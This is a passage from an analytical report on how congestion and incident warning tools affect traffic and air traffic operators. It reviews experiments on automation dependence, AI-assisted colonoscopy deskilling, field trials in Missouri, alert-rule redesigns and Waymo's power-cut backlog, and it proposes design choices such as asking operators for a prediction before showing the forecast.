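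Trust had a less consistent effect. In an earlier experiment by the same team, people who came to trust the automation more than usual were slower to respond to its failures. In the new experiment, trust had no such effect on speed, and students resolved more of the missed conflicts when their trust rose above their own average. Asking control room operators how much they trust the warnings would therefore reveal little about who is likely to overlook a conflict that the warnings miss.

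Of the two programs, highlighting is more like a congestion warning, because it directs attention and leaves the decision to the person. The experiment suggests that highlighting does less harm than automatic action, but it can't show whether highlighting does any harm, because no group worked without automation during the test. The 12-second delay would barely matter in traffic with ten minutes until spillback, but a proportionally similar delay could add a minute or two when congestion develops slowly.

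### Weighing the misses against the successes

A warning can make operators worse at handling misses and still be worth having. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unaided operators prevent 80% of jams. With a warning system, they prevent 95% of the jams it warns of but only 50% of those it misses. If it warns of 90% of jams, they prevent

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905

or about 90% overall. If it warns of only 60%, they prevent 77%, which is less than they managed alone. The two come out equal when the system warns of two-thirds of jams.

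Metzger and Parasuraman's result about a single conflict fits either case. Scoring only the events that the warning missed makes a good warning look harmful. Average performance across all events can hide a serious weakness, especially if the warning tends to miss the worst jams, perhaps because unusual events are hard to forecast.

### When people lose a picture of what they control

Experiments on movement have tested the announced or obvious withdrawal of an aid more directly than control-room experiments have. Participants in the movement experiments are usually new to the task, so the results are mostly about failure to learn.

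In *Visual dynamics cues in learning complex physical interactions*, Hasson and Jalili (2019) asked 33 young adults to guide the leg of a simulated stroke patient walking on a treadmill. Each participant held a small robotic handle, felt the leg's resistance through it, and tried to steer the ankle through three targets in every step. Seventeen participants could see the patient's thigh and shin, while the other 16 felt the same forces but saw only the ankle.

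The picture of the leg showed the structure of what the participants controlled and gave no forecast. Its counterpart in traffic would be a network map that shows how junctions connect. Participants did not learn the task better with the picture, although Hasson and Jalili had expected them to. Both groups improved, and they made similar errors for most of the practice with the patient's resistance switched on.

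After 480 steps of practice, everyone took a 30-step test without the picture and with the first two targets moved, which combined a withdrawal test with a transfer test. The group that lost the picture made larger errors at the third target in the first four steps (p < 0.001), but there was no reliable difference by the last 20 steps.

The third target hadn't moved, so the loss of the picture seems to explain the worse performance there better than the new positions do, though participants did have to approach that target along a changed path. Hasson and Jalili later removed the picture with all the targets in their original places, and the same group again did worse at the third target before catching up. A final test with the moved targets showed no reliable difference between the groups.

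Hasson and Jalili describe this as a dependency on the picture, though it seems to have been mild and to have faded with practice. Some of the difference may have had another cause, because the group with the picture was also less accurate at the third target during one period of practice when the leg was visible.

Hasson and Jalili also tested what participants had come to expect by unexpectedly switching off the leg's resistance for four separate steps near the end. Someone who has learned to expect resistance will push too hard when it disappears, so a large error is a sign of learning. The group that had practised with the picture made smaller errors at the first target (p = 0.037), but the groups did not differ at the other two. The smaller errors suggest that this group had adapted less to the leg's behaviour, though Hasson and Jalili suggest that these participants may instead have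 tensed their muscles because they were unsure what to expect.

Their explanation for the dependency is that people perform best with the information they had in practice. They cite a study by Sadeghi and colleagues in which people who could see the shape of a virtual hammer learned to use it in new directions better than people who couldn't. But the people who saw the shape could still see it during the test. Whether a cue seems to help or harm learning can therefore depend on whether the test keeps or removes it.

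### When the aid guides the hand

A more forceful aid produced a similar pattern of loss and recovery. In *Real-time motion force-feedback system with predictive-vision for improving motor accuracy*, Matsui, Aoyama and colleagues (2024) had 12 people use a hand-held device to control a robot arm with a table-tennis racket. Participants had to hit a falling ball so that it peaked as close as possible to a target.

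A camera taking 1,000 pictures a second predicted where the ball would go, and a computer calculated the ideal stroke. The device then pushed the person's hand towards a point halfway between the ideal movement and the person's own. Participants felt the effect of the forecast but never saw it. The aid was therefore more like software that partly diverts the traffic itself than like a warning.

Everyone made 312 attempts in three sets of 104. Six people had the aid in the second set only, and six never had it. The table shows how much each group reduced its average error from the first set, assuming the published figures are in metres like the rest of the set-up.

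| Set | Never assisted | Assisted in the second set |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 5.2 cm | 13.3 cm |
| Third, with no aid for anyone | 6.4 cm | 5.3 cm |

People with the aid improved more than twice as much as the control group (p = 0.02). When the aid was removed, their errors jumped back up and then fell quickly over about ten attempts. Their average for the third set was about the same as that of people who never had the aid (p = 0.97).

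This is some evidence against failure to learn. People in the assisted group had a machine pushing their hands for a third of the experiment, yet they finished about as skilled as people who had done all the work themselves. The initial rebound also can't be lost skill in the usual sense, since ten attempts would be very little time to relearn the task.

But the groups were tiny. Based on the individual results, the 95% interval for the difference in the third set runs from about 4 cm worse to 2 cm better for the assisted group. The control group had improved by only 6.4 cm, so the aid could have prevented more than half of the learning or increased it by almost a third.

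Matsui and colleagues are more hopeful, because the people who improved most with the aid also tended to improve most after it was removed. This is weak support, because they measured both improvements from the same first set, so anyone who happened to start badly would seem to improve a lot in both.

Other experiments that Matsui and colleagues review found lasting benefits from physical guidance. Beginners who learned the timing of a golf swing with a robot guiding them still had that timing seven days later. Guidance also helped people learn to steer a wheelchair, particularly those who started with little skill. In another case, a trainee received gradually weaker assistance and kept performing well after it stopped. Withdrawing an aid suddenly may therefore make people seem more dependent on it than they are.

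### When people learn first and get the forecast later

Veteran operators already know their network when they receive a new warning system. *Additive Effects of Prior Knowledge and Predictive Visual Information* (Broeker, Ewolds and colleagues, 2020) came closer to this situation by giving people practice first and a preview afterwards. The 22 participants used a joystick to follow a square along a winding path while pressing a pedal whenever they heard a high tone.

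Broeker and colleagues had people practice on a path whose middle part was the same in every trial. Twelve people knew this and ten didn't, and nine of those ten never noticed. The researchers then tested everyone with and without a preview of the next 0.4 seconds of the path.

Practice had a modest effect. Average error was about 7% lower on the familiar part than on unfamiliar parts (4.18 versus 4.49, where one unit was roughly half a centimetre on the screen). During the double task, the preview had a much larger effect, and people benefited from it immediately. In the first test, it accounted for 92% of the relevant variation in error, while familiarity accounted for 28%.

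People did best when they knew the path and also had the preview. Knowing the path helped about as much with the preview as without it (p = 0.38 for a difference), so participants apparently kept using what they knew even when they could see what was coming. This fits the prediction that a warning should harm an experienced operator's knowledge less than a newcomer's learning.

Two days later, people who had known about the repetition still did better on the familiar part, while those who hadn't known no longer showed a reliable advantage. Broeker and colleagues think it unlikely that reliance on the preview had displaced learning, but they can't rule it out. The familiar part had also begun to appear in new positions during the tests, and people's performance may have reached its limit.

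In the second session, people also reacted to the tones slightly more slowly on unfamiliar parts of the path when they had the preview (562 milliseconds, compared with 517 without it). The preview may have drawn their attention away from the tones. Similarly, a traffic operator who follows a congestion forecast closely could take longer to answer the phone.

Because nobody practised with the preview, the experiment can't show whether a forecast prevents people from learning a path. Adding a second group that had the preview from the first day and lost it on the third would make the experiment a much better test of what happens to new operators.

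### Doctors who lose an AI assistant

The best-known recent evidence for dependence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can highlight possible growths on the screen. A standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined whether doctors who had become used to AI software did worse without it. The study took place at four centres in Poland, where routine use of AI began in late 2021. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*.

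Before they had the AI software, doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, in examinations without AI, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network reports the fall as 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. After adjustment for factors including the patient's age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

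A comment published alongside the study called it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling (quoted in Healthcare in Europe, 2025). Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and told Rogelberg (2025) of Fortune that he suspected over-reliance on AI was part of the reason.

A notable strength of the design is that, once the centres had the software, examinations were randomly assigned to use it or not. Doctors therefore couldn't reserve the AI for difficult patients or for easy ones.

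However, the comparison over time was not randomised, and every centre adopted AI, so no group of doctors continued without it over the same months. Any changes in the patients, the number of examinations per day or the pressure on staff between autumn and winter could also have lowered the detection rate. Adjusting for age and sex removes only part of this problem. With 19 doctors, a sharp fall among a few could also account for much of the average decline.

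Even if AI caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. The study covered September 2021 to March 2022, so the doctors had used the software for only a few months. A doctor who has done 2,000 examinations seems unlikely to lose the ability to recognise a growth so quickly. They may have searched less carefully, perhaps because they were used to waiting for the software to mark something, although they knew it was off. A detection rate can't distinguish these explanations, but eye-tracking, a test with recorded images, or a follow-up to check whether the rate recovered after some weeks without AI could.

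In contrast, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, interprets the study's results as a reassuring sign that doctors can keep learning while they use detection software. Like a congestion warning, the software could either teach doctors what to look for or discourage them from looking elsewhere. Differences in how doctors used it could therefore explain why results from different hospitals conflict.

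### From hands, hospitals and classrooms to traffic networks

The movement experiments are most informative about the first minutes after an aid is withdrawn. In two of them, people who lost an aid did worse at first and recovered with a little practice. A traffic operator might do the same, but practice would come much more slowly, so a decline that is harmless in a laboratory could last for months in a control room. The table-tennis players could make ten attempts in a few minutes and heard the size of their error each time. An operator at a junction that is at risk of filling twice a week would need five weeks for ten attempts, and would often not find out what would have happened without a diversion.

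Learning a movement also differs from learning how traffic behaves. The people with the racket learned to coordinate their hands with a ball that always moved by the same physics, while an operator learns which roads connect, how drivers respond to signs and how a school holiday changes the morning peak. People can put much of this into words and pass it on to colleagues. That could make an operator's knowledge easier to preserve than a movement skill, or easier to replace with a written procedure that nobody understands.

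Colonoscopy is closer to the control room in other ways, since the doctors were professionals doing their normal work for months and their mistakes had consequences. But the software detects growths that are already on the screen, so it resembles an alert for a stopped car more than a forecast of a queue. A doctor without it has to look harder, whereas an operator without a forecast has to work out what will happen next. If the doctors did worse mainly because they searched carelessly, the finding would apply to an operator who stops checking cameras, but we could infer little from it about whether that operator can still predict a jam.

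Schoolwork resembles the training of new operators more than the work of veterans. A pupil, like a newcomer to a control room, can use a tool to get the right answer without learning the method, and an exam on new questions can reveal this. But exams are announced in advance, cover a fixed set of topics, allow time to think and have known right answers, whereas a network supervisor must first notice a problem, often while dealing with something else. Good exam results after a period with AI would therefore not show that an operator could handle a silent miss, and poor results would not show that experienced staff had lost skill.

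The air traffic experiments come closest to network supervision because their participants had to predict events between moving vehicles. They support the expectation that operators used to good automation will respond more slowly to some of its misses, or overlook them. There is so far only indirect support for the larger claim that months of congestion warnings would leave operators with a poor understanding of their network. The most relevant sign of lasting harm is the fall in adenoma detection, which has other possible explanations. The evidence that people recover is equally indirect, since it comes from a few dozen people who practised for hours or days on tasks that didn't involve a network.

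## Evidence from working traffic centres and driverless fleets

Professional operators in control rooms already use forecast alerts while handling real traffic. But traffic centres have little reason to switch off a working alert to see how operators manage without it, so field studies mostly report how accurate the alerts were and whether operators liked them.

### Crash forecasts on a Missouri interstate

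Between 2019 and 2023, the Missouri Department of Transportation (MoDOT) rebuilt a part of Interstate 270 near St. Louis that carries more than 135,000 vehicles a day. It used a federal grant to try new software in its traffic management centre, where about five people watch roughly 650 cameras between other tasks. WSP USA's *I-270 Predictive Layered Operations Initiatives* (2024) evaluates the trial. The evaluation was not independent, because WSP, an engineering firm, had also represented MoDOT on the road project and supported the trial throughout.

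One tool warned, usually a day ahead, that crashes were likely on a particular stretch of interstate, in one direction of travel and within a three-hour window. These forecasts concerned crashes instead of congestion, and their lead time was far longer than ten minutes.

Each quarter, WSP compared a month of these predictions with the crashes MoDOT recorded. In the first seven checks, between 1.4% and 5.4% of the marked areas had a crash in the right direction of travel. In the eighth, in October 2023, 10.9% did. By then the vendor was showing operators fewer areas, using current as well as historical data, and predicting for one hour instead of three.

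These percentages are positive predictive values, and operators' own interventions can't have distorted them, because MoDOT didn't act on a single prediction.

In October 2023 the tool marked 369 areas, or about 12 a day, and roughly 40 of them had a crash. With that many areas, chance alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, but one good month is limited evidence.

WSP doesn't report how many crashes the tool missed, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. The region's interstates averaged 10,535 crashes a year, or about 880 a month. If October was typical and each successful prediction matched one crash, the tool predicted fewer than 5% of that month's crashes.

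The evaluation also does not compare the tool with a simple rule, such as marking the same busy stretches every weekday afternoon. The model relied heavily on clusters of past crashes, so for a long time it marked almost nothing on Interstate 44, one of the region's busiest roads, where crashes were scattered.

### Was 10.9% too low to act on?

MoDOT gave low accuracy and a staff shortage as reasons for not acting. The cost–loss rule suggests that low accuracy alone may not have been a good reason, at least by the end.

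MoDOT puts the cost of a crash at between $12,300, when nobody is hurt, and about $11.7 million, when somebody dies. With the mix of crashes on these interstates, the average is about $108,000. WSP cites a study in Nashville in which police patrols reduced crashes by 20% in places with a history of them. If a patrol in a marked area had the same effect, its expected benefit would be:

0.109 × 0.20 × $108,000 ≈ $2,350

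An hour of patrol would then be worthwhile on average if it cost less than that, even though nine out of ten patrols would go to places where no crash was coming. However, a patrol car sent to a marked area might also have prevented crashes in the area it left. The benefit of the forecast is only the difference between what the patrol would prevent in the two areas, and nobody measured that difference.

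WSP made its own projection. With patrols in 30% of the marked areas and 10.9% accuracy, it estimated that all the tools together would prevent about 125 crashes a year. The published totals fit a calculation in which faster detection of incidents prevents 56 of these and the patrols prevent the other 69:

10,535 × 0.109 × 0.30 × 0.20 ≈ 69

This calculation appears to use 10.9% as the share of all crashes that the tool predicted, but it is the share of predictions that came true. At October's rate, the marked areas would contain about 480 crashes a year, not the implied 1,150. The patrols would prevent about 29 of them, less than half the number projected.

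### Ten minutes sooner, some of the time

The same vendor supplied a detection tool that combined reports from connected cars, the navigation app Waze, cameras and emergency dispatch systems. According to the evaluation's summary, the tool identified incidents 10 minutes earlier on average.

That figure covers only the incidents the tool reported first, which were between 41% and 54% of the total, depending on the month. For the rest, it was no faster than MoDOT's other sources, and sometimes slower. An earlier report also doesn't guarantee that help arrives earlier. WSP had planned to measure changes in speed and travel time but couldn't, and it had no earlier response times for comparison.

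The projection of 56 fewer crashes depends on several assumptions. About 4.2% of crashes in the region are secondary, meaning they result from an earlier one. WSP cites research from Virginia in which the chance of a secondary crash rose by 2.8% for every minute that the first incident remained a hazard. The projection also assumes that reporting an incident 10 minutes sooner clears the road 10 minutes sooner, which would be true only if everything after the report took as long as before.

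Crashes on the rebuilt stretch fell from 672 in 2022 to 510 in 2023. But construction was ending, traffic was still changing after the pandemic, and the evaluation didn't compare the stretch with a similar road without the tools. WSP accepts that the detection tool's effect on these numbers is unclear. The crash forecasts can't have contributed to the fall, since nobody acted on them.

### What the operators thought of the tools

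WSP interviewed staff in January 2023 and asked them to rate the tools out of 5. A separate video analytics product scanned the camera feeds for stopped vehicles, congestion and pedestrians.

| Group | Video analytics | Crash forecasts and incident detection |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic centre operators | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Emergency responders | Not used | 3.67 |
| Managers | 3.25 | 2.88 |

More than 80% of the traffic centre operators said they logged into both tools frequently. The second column is weak evidence of whether they accepted the forecasts, because it combines a forecast that MoDOT never acted on with a detection tool that operators used every day. The interviews also took place nine months before the forecasts reached their best accuracy.

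Video analytics had the advantage of reporting what a camera could already see. In the months of 2023 that WSP checked, 94% of the congestion alerts and 92% of the alerts for stopped vehicles or objects were correct, but only 66% of the slow-traffic alerts were. The system produced about 1,000 alerts a month, each with a short video clip that an operator could check.

The incident detection tool often sent several alerts about the same incident, and operators complained of losing time on events they had just verified. Duplicate alerts are correct, so they don't count as false alarms, and a control room that judged its alerts only by the share that were true would overlook the time lost to them.

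### A forecast that staff had little chance to practise with

The third Missouri tool, Integrated Modeling for Road Condition Prediction (IMRCP), came closest to forecasting congestion. This Federal Highway Administration research system combines weather, roadworks and traffic data to predict conditions up to eight hours ahead, but MoDOT wanted it mainly for snow.

St. Louis had only one day with about two inches or more of snow in each of the trial's two winters, so WSP never verified the forecasts. It also dropped its planned staff interviews because hardly anyone used the system.

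Staff had good reasons to avoid IMRCP. It could suggest how much salt and how many trucks each stretch of road needed, but someone first had to enter a lot of data during a snowstorm. MoDOT's existing tools automatically gave the number of trucks for each zone. Maintenance engineers also struggled to remember how to use IMRCP's planning tool and interpret its results at short notice.

Bainbridge argued that people need practice to keep up their knowledge of a network, and the same seems to apply to their knowledge of a forecasting tool. Operators are especially likely to lose this knowledge when the tool is for rare emergencies. A congestion warning that appears every morning would give them plenty of practice at using it, but perhaps less at managing traffic without it.

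### When one busy minute triggers a 15-minute alert

American air traffic managers have used congestion forecasts for much longer. Their Monitor/Alert software predicts how many aircraft will be in a sector during each minute and colours crowded sectors on the map. If the predicted count exceeds the sector's threshold in any one minute, the software puts the whole 15-minute interval on alert. In *New Ways of Looking at Sector Demand and Sector Alerts*, Gilbo and Smith (2011) of the Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre, criticise this rule.

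Suppose a sector's threshold is 15 aircraft, and the software predicts 16 at 12:06 but fewer than 15 in every other minute from 12:00 to 12:15. The sector goes on alert for the whole period, even though a controller can usually cope with one busy minute. If the next update moves one flight slightly, the count falls to 15 and the alert disappears, but the update after that may bring it back.

The fixed intervals also make the total alert time depend on when the busy minutes fall. Two busy minutes at 12:14 and 12:15 fall into different intervals and produce half an hour of alerts, whereas two at 12:06 and 12:07 produce only 15 minutes.

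Flight predictions are too uncertain to justify this attention to single minutes. At 45 minutes' notice, the error in predicted sector entry times had a standard deviation of about 4 minutes for airborne flights and about 15 minutes for flights still on the ground. Even a correct prediction that a sector will be busy may therefore get the minute wrong.

### Patterns and probabilities

Gilbo and Smith's first alternative issues an alert when several overloaded minutes fall close together. Its two settings are the number of overloaded minutes needed to start an alert and the number of normal minutes in a row needed to end it. Under a "3 on, 3 off" rule, an alert needs at least three overloaded minutes, with no gap of three or more normal minutes between them.

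In their example, the first group of overloaded minutes runs from 12:01 to 12:11, with gaps of only one or two minutes, and produces one alert. Two more overloaded minutes, at 12:17 and 12:19, are too few to trigger an alert. Three in a row from 12:24 produce another. The sector is on alert for 14 minutes in total, compared with 30 under the existing rule.

The second alternative replaces each minute's count with a weighted average of the counts around it. The weights reflect how early or late flights tend to be. To take an invented case, suppose the software predicts 8 aircraft in every minute except one, when it predicts 13, and that the busy minute has a weight of 0.2. The expected count for that minute is:

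0.2 × 13 + 0.8 × 8 = 9

With a threshold of 10, there is no alert. If the peak lasts five minutes and those minutes have a combined weight of 0.7, the expected count in the middle is 11.5, and the sector goes on alert.

Gilbo and Smith applied the rules to recorded predictions from April 2009 and April 2010. The table shows some of the results.

| Rule | Alerts | Total minutes on alert |
|---|---|---|
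| Any minute over the threshold (existing rule) | 783 | 17,610 |
| 3 on, 3 off | 518 | 4,007 |
| 5 on, 5 off | 302 | 3,316 |
| 8 on, 8 off | 143 | 2,508 |
| Weighted average | 64 | 1,060 |

The predictions exceeded the threshold for only 4,365 minutes, so the existing rule kept sectors on alert for about four times as long as the predicted overload. All the alternatives produced far less alerting overall, although in a few busy New York sectors some of the pattern rules split long alerts into a larger number of short ones.

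However, Gilbo and Smith did not check which alerts corresponded to real overloads, so the table can't show whether the rules that produced fewer alerts removed false alarms or useful warnings. One sector had 73 minutes above the threshold on 28 April 2010. The existing rule put it on alert for 435 minutes, and the weighted average never put it on alert. Either result could be a serious mistake, depending on how many aircraft actually arrived.

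The weighted average also sets the level of risk that triggers an alert. An expected count equal to the threshold means roughly a 50% chance of exceeding it, so a 40% chance produces no alert. Under the cost–loss rule, a manager who could prevent a serious overload with a minor measure might want to act at 20%.

Gilbo and Smith's third approach deals with this by calculating the probability of an overload directly. The software could issue an alert when that probability exceeds a chosen percentage, or show managers the probability and let them decide whether to act or wait. Gilbo and Smith considered this the most satisfactory way to look at demand, but also a bigger change from the yes-or-no alerts managers were used to.

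The criticisms of the existing rule came largely from traffic managers. After further discussions with them, Gilbo, Smith and McKinney (2014), in *A New Approach to Monitoring and Alerting Congestion in Airspace Sectors*, added a second kind of alert for brief overloads, because managers have to pay attention even to a single overloaded minute. These alerts might appear in pink, and those for longer overloads in red or yellow. Managers would know more about how serious a problem was, but many of the short alerts that the pattern rule had removed would return. Neither report tested the rules with managers at work, so it is unknown whether the rules would improve their decisions.

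### Controllers who moved before the alert

If false alarms make operators ignore true warnings, operators should respond more slowly in control rooms with more false alarms. Wickens and colleagues tested this in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), using recordings of about 500 real alerts from five American air traffic control centres. Each alert warned a controller that two aircraft might soon come too close together.

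Nearly half of the alerts were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored the true ones or took longer to respond. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

The controllers could see the aircraft on radar and were already predicting their paths, so they could recognise many alerts as false. An operator who receives a congestion forecast for a road that still looks clear has much less to check it against. The study therefore supports only the conclusion that false alarms do little harm when people can judge the situation for themselves.

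It also compares existing centres, which differ in traffic, staff and procedures as well as in false alerts. With only five centres, a modest effect on response times could easily go unnoticed.

Still, the recordings offer partial evidence of unassisted performance, which most field data lack. A controller who acts before the alert has predicted the conflict without its help. The evidence is only partial because controllers who know that an alert will follow might behave differently if they knew it wouldn't.

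### What operators know that the software doesn't use

Road traffic centres seem to have been less tolerant of false alarms. Williams and Guin surveyed American centres in *Traffic Management Center Use of Incident Detection Algorithms* (2007) and found that high false-alarm rates had limited the use of software that detects crashes from changes in traffic flow. Unlike an air traffic controller with a few aircraft in a sector, an operator responsible for hundreds of miles of road can't keep all of it in mind, so every alert takes some work to check.

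Operators in Virginia's traffic control rooms may not need more data. *Transportation Operations Center Operator Retention and Workload Mitigation Strategies* (2025), from the state's transport research council (VTRC), draws on observation of the control rooms and interviews with operators and managers. It found no significant need for tools that combine incoming data, but operators did have trouble with the systems for data output. A forecast warning would add to the incoming information and could make the job harder for an operator who is already busy passing information on.

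Operators also know things that the alerts leave out. In Missouri, they compared each congestion alert with what they expected on that road at that time, and looked for a cause only when the two differed. The video software could correctly report a queue every afternoon without showing whether a particular day's queue was unusual.

Most of the false video alerts occurred when a camera wasn't in its normal position, often because an operator had turned it to look at something. The operator would know why the picture had changed, but the software still analysed it as if the camera were facing the usual way. Designers could fix this by pausing the alerts whenever someone moves the camera.

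The air traffic managers' knowledge would be harder to add. They knew that one overloaded minute in a sector is usually manageable. Gilbo and colleagues turned that into a rule with two settings, but did not resolve whether every sector should have the same settings. A sector where many routes cross may become difficult with fewer aircraft than one where all the aircraft fly in the same direction, and the people who work in a sector are probably the best judges of when it becomes difficult.

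### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic signals across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some also send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to an account Waymo published a few days later, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many sent requests at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

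Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services in the state, said it was looking into what had happened.

The backlog behaved much like a queue of vehicles at a junction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's assistants can together answer 100 requests a minute. At 90 requests a minute, most cars wait only seconds. If an outage raises the rate to 130, the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After 10 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 3 minutes to reach an assistant.

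A car that waits 3 minutes at a junction holds up the vehicles behind it. Some of those may be robotaxis that then need help too, so the delay can lead to more requests. Smith observed stalled robotaxis blocking one another, which suggests that something like this may have happened, although photographs can't show how much it added to the backlog.

A single car's request looks the same whether one signal is dark or a thousand are, so no assistant could have predicted this from one request. Someone watching the whole fleet might have, because once the signals failed, the number of cars heading for the affected streets would have given a rough forecast of requests several minutes ahead, perhaps in time to hold some cars back.

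Waymo's account describes no such forecast, so we can't tell from this episode whether one would have helped. But the episode does show that the demand on remote operators can depend on the state of the whole network, even when each deals with one car at a time.

The company's main response was to reduce the number of requests. It said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should help in the next power cut, but a different event, such as an earthquake or a flood, could still cause hundreds of cars to send requests at once.

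### Nobody turned the warnings off

None of these studies measured how well operators performed without their alerts once they were used to them. WSP asked staff in Missouri whether the tools were useful, but not whether the staff had become better at predicting jams or crashes. A rating of 4 therefore doesn't indicate how much an operator learned from two years of alerts.

The gap in the evidence is wider for air traffic managers, who used forecast alerts as an ordinary part of the job. The Volpe reports compare alert rules with each other but not with having no alerts, so they can't show whether a manager who started work with Monitor/Alert understands the airspace as well as one who learned without it.

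Staff turnover makes the question harder to answer from existing records. A centre may do worse during a software failure simply because its experienced operators have left.

Traffic centres' logs may already contain some evidence, because operators have to work without alerts when the software fails or is offline for maintenance. Comparing those hours with similar ones when the software was working would give a rough measure of unassisted performance, provided that the failures didn't coincide with storms or power cuts. On ordinary days, a centre could count how often its operators acted before the warning came, as Wickens and colleagues did with their recordings.

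## Designing and testing warning tools

The designers of a warning tool decide when it sounds, what it shows along with the alarm, and whether operators have to think for themselves first. Managers decide how often staff practise without the tool. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from small experiments on other tasks, so a control room should also test a tool on its own operators before relying on it.

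### Matching each warning to an action

An operator can usually respond to a jam in several ways, which need different amounts of notice. At the junction with the stalled lorry, a diversion needs at least 6 minutes and is worthwhile when the chance of congestion is above 20%. Suppose the operator can also lengthen a green light, which takes 2 minutes in all and adds 5 vehicle-hours of delay on the side roads. This avoids 40 vehicle-hours of delay if congestion would otherwise occur, so it is worthwhile when the chance of congestion is above 12.5%. The table applies these time and probability thresholds to an invented forecast that becomes more reliable as the jam approaches.

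| Notice | Warnings that are right | Divert traffic | Lengthen the green light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 10% | Too unreliable | Too unreliable |
| 8 minutes | 32% | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| 4 minutes | 60% | Too late | Worthwhile |

A good tool would give its first warning 8 minutes ahead and, for operators who had decided to wait, an update at 4 minutes. If the first warning came at 12 minutes, operators would mostly learn to ignore it. Delaying it until 8 minutes also gives them four more minutes to notice the problem themselves.

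This argument is based on arithmetic, not experiments, and using it requires the control room to measure how long its own actions take. If a message sign takes 10 minutes to change, as in the North Carolina example, the 8-minute warning comes too late to divert traffic by sign. The thresholds are also wrong when the alternative road is already full, because a diversion then avoids much less delay than usual.

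### Showing the queue and its cause

An operator who sees only an alarm has nothing to check it against. At the junction with the lorry, the screen could also show how fast vehicles are arriving and leaving, how much room is left on the road, and that the lorry is blocking a lane. The operator could then work out when the road will fill, and recognise the same situation next time without the alarm.

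Ecological interface design uses a display that makes a system's physical limits visible, so that people can reason about them instead of following a single recommended answer. *Exploring Short-Term Training Effects of Ecological Interfaces* (Borst, Visser and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people keep any benefit after the display is gone. The participants were 16 aerospace students at Delft who learned to keep simulated aircraft apart.

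When a student selected an aircraft, the display showed the speeds and headings it could fly, with a triangle marking those that would bring it too close to another aircraft. An arrow showed the selected aircraft's current speed and heading. If the arrow lay inside the triangle, the student could see which turn would move it out.

Every student learned five standard solutions, such as sending the slower aircraft behind the faster one. Half of them also had the display on the first day and during a short recap on the second. They then practised without it for nearly an hour before the final test. In two of the five test scenes, the standard solution would not work because of a third aircraft.

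Borst and colleagues analysed the results of 14 students, seven of whom had trained with the display. The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they resolved conflicts, but the students who had trained with the display sent aircraft on shorter detours in four of the five scenes. They also thought aloud about several solutions and their wider effects in 11 of 35 trials, compared with 4 of 35 for the other group. In the scene where paths crossed at right angles, one of the seven students who had trained with the display chose the wrong aircraft to turn, compared with three of the seven who had not.

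So the display may have left the students with a habit of considering the whole situation. With seven people in each group and many comparisons, some of these differences could easily be due to chance. The students also had an hour of practice without the display, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of a sudden display failure.

*Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance*, by Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente, describes a much longer experiment with this kind of display. For six months, people started up, adjusted and shut down a simulated heating process and dealt with faults, using either a display of the system's constraints or a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments. According to Borst and colleagues, people who used the constraint display gained skill and knowledge, but some learned only superficially and came to depend on it. These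 participants had received no initial training and did not think actively about what the display showed. Partly for this reason, Borst and colleagues taught both of their own groups the standard solutions.

A richer display also takes longer to read, as Tielrooij's participants found with uncertain landing times. A busy operator may want the alarm first and the details on request. If the forecast comes from a machine-learning model that combines hundreds of measurements, there may be no single cause to show, and the operator could learn something false from a tool that displays the most plausible one anyway.

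### Asking for a prediction first

Operators who have to predict congestion before seeing the forecast get practice that a warning would otherwise take away. For example, an operator might enter "70% chance that this junction fills within 15 minutes" and then see the software's estimate. These predictions would also give the control room a record of how well its staff understand the network.

Experiments with other kinds of advice suggest that people are less likely to accept a wrong answer if they make their own decision before seeing the advice. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, describes work by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) on this and other ways to make people think before they follow a recommendation. These methods slightly reduced over-reliance, meaning agreement with the software when it is wrong. They did not significantly improve task performance,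 and participants liked them less than the alternatives.

Deciding first can also make people too stubborn. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies in which radiologists who examined X-rays before receiving AI advice became less likely to use it, even when the AI was more accurate than they were. An operator who has just typed "10%" might also dismiss a good warning. None of these findings shows that people who predict first know more once the advice is gone, though that possible benefit is the main reason to try it in a control room.

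If the software asks the operator for a prediction only when it has a warning to give, the question itself serves as a warning. In the invented system with congestion in 5% of periods, the operator would learn from the question alone that the chance of congestion had risen to 32%.

The software could instead ask its question in one period in 20, chosen at random. Over 1,000 periods it would ask 50 questions, and only about 7 of the 140 warnings would be delayed until the operator answered. Only two or three of those 50 periods would be congested, so the software could also ask after every road closure, which the operator already knows about.

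An operator who gets 10 minutes' notice and needs 6 to act has time to answer a 30-second question before seeing the warning. With only 6 minutes' notice, that delay could cause the spillback, so the software should show urgent warnings immediately.

### Giving evidence instead of a verdict

Miller proposes a larger change. He describes two friends who help with difficult decisions. Bluster always announces an answer and defends it, while Prudence asks what you are considering and gives evidence for and against it. Miller argues that most decision aids behave like Bluster, and that people would make better use of one like Prudence. In traffic, an operator might suggest that a queue will clear by itself. The software could then show that a tow truck has arrived, which supports the suggestion, and that arrivals still exceed departures by 6 vehicles a minute, which counts against it.

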